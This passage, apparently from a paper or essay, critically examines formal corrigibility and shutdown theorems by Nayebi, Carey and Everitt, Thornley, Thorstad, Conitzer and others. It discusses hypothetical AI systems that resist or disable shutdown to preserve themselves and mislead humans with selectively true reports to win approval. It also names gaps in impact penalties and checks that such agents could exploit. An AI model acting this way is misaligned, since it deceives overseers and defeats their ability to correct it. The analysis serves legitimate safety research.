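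Much of this conclusion follows from the rules of the game. Disabling the switch is part of acting at once, so an assistant that waits can't have tampered with it. If the human then says "off", the game ends in shutdown and the assistant can't refuse. So the first part of the theorem shows that an assistant will ask permission if asking matters more to it than everything else. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that a system would obey if it could still resist after asking.

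### True messages that mislead

The truthfulness utility is +1 if each sentence is true of the actual situation and of what the assistant has observed. Mary's reply about her ex-boyfriend would pass this test because it contained nothing false, even though it misled John.

An assistant can mislead a human with a true report. Suppose it proposes to delete old files, and its task utility rewards free disk space. Last night's backup of the sales records succeeded, but the backup of the finance records failed. The assistant reports that the sales backup succeeded, and the human assumes everything is safe and approves the deletion. The assistant gets +1 for truthfulness, and would also get +1 for sending no message. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the report is deceptive if the assistant chose it to get approval.

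Nayebi acknowledges in the proof that a truthful message can omit crucial information, and adds the impact penalty to stop irreversible actions that the human hasn't explicitly approved, but here the human has approved the action. In the last step of the proof, the assistant also chooses, from the true messages with the least impact, the one whose expected effect on the human's reply is best for the task utility. This may be harmless if that utility matches what the human wants, but corrigibility is meant for cases where it doesn't. Soares and colleagues described the agent's normal goal as potentially flawed and therefore untrusted.

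In the 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi adds a measure to the impact penalty and says it penalises any change in the probability that someone switches the assistant off. However, the formula takes the highest probability over all the ways the rest of the world might behave. It therefore measures whether someone could reach the switch, and it stays the same if a misleading message persuades everyone to leave the switch alone.

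Soares and colleagues had a more general objection to penalties for deception. An agent that still gains by misleading people has a reason to search for ways to mislead them that fall outside its definition of "deception". A gap between a definition and a word is more dangerous here than in the case of heaps, because the agent may look for it.

The formula is too strict about honest mistakes because it treats them as lies. Suppose the assistant is 95 per cent sure that the deletion will destroy the finance records. If it warns the human, the human will switch it off, which is worth 0. If it says nothing, the human will approve the deletion, which is worth −1 if the records are destroyed and 0 if they aren't. With the weights above, the warning lowers expected truthfulness by 0.6 (a 5 per cent chance of losing 12) but avoids an expected loss of 0.95 on the task. The best policy is therefore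 to give the warning, although it is false one time in twenty.

This contradicts the theorem, which says that an optimal assistant sends only true messages. The proof replaces each false sentence with a true one or with silence, which the assistant can do only if it knows which sentences are false. If we raise the weight on truthfulness to 10, and the two weights above it to match, the assistant avoids the risk of a false statement by keeping quiet, and the human approves the deletion. The proof supports only the claim that an assistant that knows whether its sentences are true will say nothing false.

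### Learned utilities and longer tasks

Real systems would have to learn these utilities, so Nayebi also bounds the probability that an imperfect assistant fails to wait, lies or incurs an impact penalty. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned total and ε_ctrl the amount by which the assistant's planning falls short of the best. The probability of failure is at most

C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

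where C depends on how comfortably the weights meet the three conditions. For the weights above, C is 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 16 per cent.

Nayebi's abstract describes learning each utility to a given mean squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error in any situation. A learned utility could be accurate on average and badly wrong in a rare situation, such as when somebody urgently needs to turn the system off. The bound supports a claim about a system only if we know the system's largest error, which tests on typical cases don't reveal.

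Another theorem covers tasks with many rounds, in which the assistant may create other agents. These agents obey shutdown commands because Nayebi stipulates that they inherit the five utilities. The proof also requires the immediate gain from behaving safely to outweigh anything that might follow. Nayebi notes that raising the top weight can't achieve this when the discount rate is 0.5 or more, and suggests clipping the rewards, but doesn't work out that version. Without clipping, the ordering of the weights lowers the limit on the discount rate further, and all the conditions can hold together only if the next round counts for less than a tenth as much as the present one. At such rates, the bound multiplies the errors by more than a billion over ten rounds, so it guarantees almost nothing about a system that makes any mistakes.

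### Checking an arbitrary agent

Someone might hack the assistant and replace its utilities. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof follows the usual pattern for undecidability. For any computer program, Nayebi constructs an agent that does nothing unless the program stops, in which case it does something catastrophic.

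This result carries over to the ordinary concept fairly well, because the proof needs only clear cases. We can define the catastrophic act as disabling the off switch while someone is trying to use it, which is incorrigible on any reasonable definition. But if corrigibility depends on how an agent is disposed to act, someone might call the imagined agent incorrigible even if the program never stops. The safest claim is that no general test can tell whether an arbitrary agent will ever resist correction. We might still prove that a particular agent, or a restricted class of agents, never will.

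The problem becomes decidable if we ask only about a limited number of steps, since we can run the agent for that many steps and see what it does. An agent that misbehaves one step later still passes. Nayebi calls this bounded case a "decidable island" and proves that a randomised check takes a manageable amount of time and can keep the agent's details private.

The check also doesn't match the definition. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one whose probability of a violation within the limit is zero, but an agent passes the check if its estimated probability is below a quarter. With enough runs, an agent that disables its switch one time in ten would normally pass. If neither the agent nor the environment involves chance, a violation happens on every run or on none, so passing supports the claim that the agent doesn't violate corrigibility within the limit, up to a small probability of error,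 but passing supports a much weaker claim if either involves chance.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use a different definition and a different name, "shutdown instructability". Their main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might influence whether a user asks it to stop, and it might open a new window after being told to stop. A system is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

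1. Obedience: if the user requests shutdown, the system and any agents it has created shut down.
2. Vigilance: the system ensures that the user requests shutdown whenever, given what the user can observe, carrying on has a lower expected utility than shutting down.
3. Caution: shutting the system down would not leave the user worse off than a neutral level of utility, on average.

Caution is there because a system could make itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant user would never turn it off.

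Carey and Everitt prove that such a system is beneficial, meaning that the user's expected utility is at least neutral. The vigilant user asks the system to stop whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, and it does. So the user does at least as well as if the system always shut down, which the caution condition ensures is at least neutral. For example, if half of users would gain 1 from a conversation, the other half would lose 1, and each knows which group they are in, an obedient chatbot that manipulates nobody gives them an average of 1/2.

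Shutdown instructability doesn't rule out every kind of manipulation. Carey and Everitt say that a shutdown instructable system might cure cancer but also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant user would let it continue because the benefits outweigh the harm. The general list of requirements for corrigibility forbids this manipulation, so shutdown instructability isn't sufficient for corrigibility.

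Meeting the definition isn't necessary for corrigibility either. A system that controls an electricity network might accept every correction but not count as cautious, because switching it off suddenly could be dangerous. And a system that is instructable with an attentive user might not be with an inattentive one, because the definition describes the system and the user together. The theorem therefore supports a claim about benefit, that a system which obeys, keeps its user vigilant and can be shut down without loss does the user no net harm on average.

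Another of their results is closer to the ordinary idea of control. A chatbot might work out what its user wants and stop exactly when it should, while ignoring the user's instructions. It would be beneficial, but it would obstruct a user who just wanted to be obeyed. Carey and Everitt prove that a system is obedient and its users are vigilant if and only if it never leaves them worse off than shutdown would, even if their wishes change, as long as the changes don't make them less vigilant.

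Vigilance is hard to put into practice because its definition refers to the user's true utility function. Carey and Everitt point out that designers who knew that function could program the system to maximise it and would have little need of instructions. Carey and Everitt also examine methods that make an agent indifferent to whether it receives a shutdown instruction. To prove that these methods produce instructable systems, they need to assume that an indifferent agent leaves its user vigilant. They state this "bridging assumption" openly, and it is much like a bridge premise in our sense.

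Nayebi uses Carey and Everitt's theorem to show that the assistant with five utilities is beneficial. But Carey and Everitt require the system to ensure that the user is vigilant, whereas Nayebi assumes this. The assumption excludes the human who failed to ask about the finance backup. The proof therefore relies on it for much of what one might have expected the truthfulness utility to provide.

### Corrigible without being beneficial

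Nayebi also uses two examples to prove that neither corrigibility nor net benefit guarantees the other. In the first, the proposed action is worth −2 and being switched off is worth −1. The assistant always asks permission and never lies, but the human always approves, so the result is −2. In the second, the action is worth slightly more than 0 and being switched off is worth 0. The assistant disables the switch and acts without asking, but the human still benefits.

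These examples carry over well to the ordinary concept. A system that asks and then does what it is told is very clearly behaving corrigibly, and one that disables the switch is very clearly not. We can therefore say without qualification that a corrigible system may do harm and an incorrigible one may do good. A company that has proved its system corrigible shouldn't advertise it as harmless, or the reverse.

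### Thornley's theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley approached the problem from the other side in 2024, by asking which agents will interfere with a shutdown button. As Thorstad sets out the argument, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Thornley assumes the following:

1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which others are available.
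2. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. It prefers a higher chance of something it likes more.
4. It is indifferent to swapping chances between outcomes it likes equally.
5. It plans by predicting what it would do later and working backwards.
6. It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what results.

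According to the theorem, such an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. Under assumption 6, the agent values an unpressed button equally however it came about, so if it prefers that outcome, under assumption 3 it chooses the action most likely to leave the button unpressed. For example, suppose an unpressed button is worth 10 to the agent and a pressed one is worth 2. If the agent can reduce the chance of a press from 50 to 10 per cent, doing so raises its expected value from 6 to 9.2.

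That example leaves out what an agent must give up to interfere. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Thornley proved three theorems showing that agents of this sort will often try to influence the button even when they must give something up to do so. Whether a particular agent interferes depends on whether it would have to give up more than it is willing to.

### An agent that nobody has asked to stop

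Thorstad accepts the first five assumptions for the sake of argument, but replies that the theorem describes agents that nobody has asked to shut down. He compares them to his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. The dog's preference before the command doesn't show what it prefers afterwards.

A request could change an artificial agent's preferences in two ways. First, it is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous. Suppose that after a request our agent sees a 5 per cent chance that carrying on will lead to a catastrophe worth −1,000. An unpressed button is then worth −40.5 instead of 10, so the agent would rather be shut down. This is consistent with the theorem, which now implies that the agent will press the button. Second, the agent may care about respecting people's wishes. Ignoring a request would then be bad in itself, which contradicts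 assumption 6.

A defender of Thornley could reply that the agent may act before anyone makes a request. If it disables the button on Monday because it expects to do better by staying on, a request on Tuesday comes too late, even if it would have changed the agent's mind. This reply answers Thorstad's point about evidence well, since the evidence doesn't arrive until Tuesday. It is weaker against his point about respect, because an agent that cares about people's wishes might leave the button alone on Monday too.

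The request might also not change the agent's mind. A catastrophe for humans lowers the value the agent expects only if it cares about humans or needs them. Soares and colleagues described a system that is unsure what satisfies people and tries to find out. It might learn which drugs make people feel best, then resist being turned off so that it could keep giving them the drugs. Thorstad points to systems that learn a person's values from their behaviour as a standard solution, but Carey and Everitt report that such systems may ignore instructions if they start from inaccurate assumptions or if the person is less rational than expected.

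Thorstad agrees that one could rescue the argument by assuming agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, but says this assumption needs its own defence. Thornley argues that it would be hard to create agents that always do what we want, or to train them not to want to manipulate the button. Thorstad replies that this falls far short of showing that they would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

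The disagreement is about assumptions, not about what "press" or "prevent" means, so adding the request to the formal model could help. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) does this and examines what would make blocking a shutdown always worse for an agent that has received the request. Experiments can help too. Thorstad cites a Google DeepMind team that completely eliminated shutdown resistance in three models by telling them how to comply. Telling them the reason also worked.

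Thornley's theorem supports the claim that an agent that meets the six assumptions and expects to do better if it stays on will try to prevent its shutdown if it can do so without giving up much. It doesn't establish how many agents are like this, a question that is also open for the power-seeking theorems.

### Agents that want to be shut down

The theorem also implies that an agent that prefers to be shut down will try to press its own button. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes using this as a failsafe. An AI system's main goal would be to shut itself down, and it would work on other tasks only while it couldn't reach the button. Its designers would put the button just outside a deliberately weak enclosure, so that a system with any worrying ability could get out and press it.

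Conitzer sketches a proof that nobody would then create a dangerous system. It assumes that every dangerous level of ability is higher than some level that is enough to escape the weak enclosure, and that people will test a system between those two levels before building a dangerous one. It also assumes that this system will press the button immediately and that people will then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer counts as dangerous a few named abilities and "anything else that would be dangerous", so the definition can hardly be too narrow. The argument depends entirely on its assumptions, which Conitzer calls rather strong.

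This system would deliberately violate the button list, which forbids an agent from seeking its own shutdown. Thorstad leaves that condition out of his version of the problem because it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. Conitzer's argument supports the claim that people who test in small steps and stop at the first escape won't create a dangerous system, but it doesn't show that the system would accept any other correction.

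### "Usefulness" and usefulness

Thornley proposes building agents that have no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later. They would prefer one course of events to another only if both were the same length, so the theorem would not imply that they have a reason to interfere with the shutdown button. *The Veto Variable* notes that this proposal also avoids the paper's own argument about human oversight, because that argument assumes that an agent can compare any two outcomes.

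Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents of this kind in 2026, in small grid games where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. As Thorstad explains, they scored the agents on "Neutrality", which is highest when every possible game length is equally likely, and on "Usefulness". For each game length, they divided the coins an agent is expected to collect by the most that any agent could expect to collect. Usefulness is the average of these ratios, weighted by how often the agent ends up with each length.

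Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in the short game and at most 10 in the long one.

| Agent | Average coins | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays the short game perfectly | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plays each game half the time, perfectly | 5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Always plays the long game perfectly | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Always plays the long game and misses one coin | 9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The last agent collects nine times as many coins as the first but has a lower Usefulness. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues know their measure departs from the ordinary notion of usefulness and think the expected number of coins captures that notion better. He objects that the agents they want would choose a short game as often as a long one, no matter how many coins the long game offered, and he regards this as performance given up for safety.

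The measure is a sensible replacement for the ordinary concept of usefulness, because an agent rewarded for its total number of coins would learn to delay its shutdown, which the training is meant to prevent. The measure instead scores how well an agent uses whatever time it has. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores, which supports the claim that, in these games, they collected nearly as many coins as they could in the time they had, without favouring longer games. But a buyer who read that the agents were nearly as useful as possible would expect many more coins.
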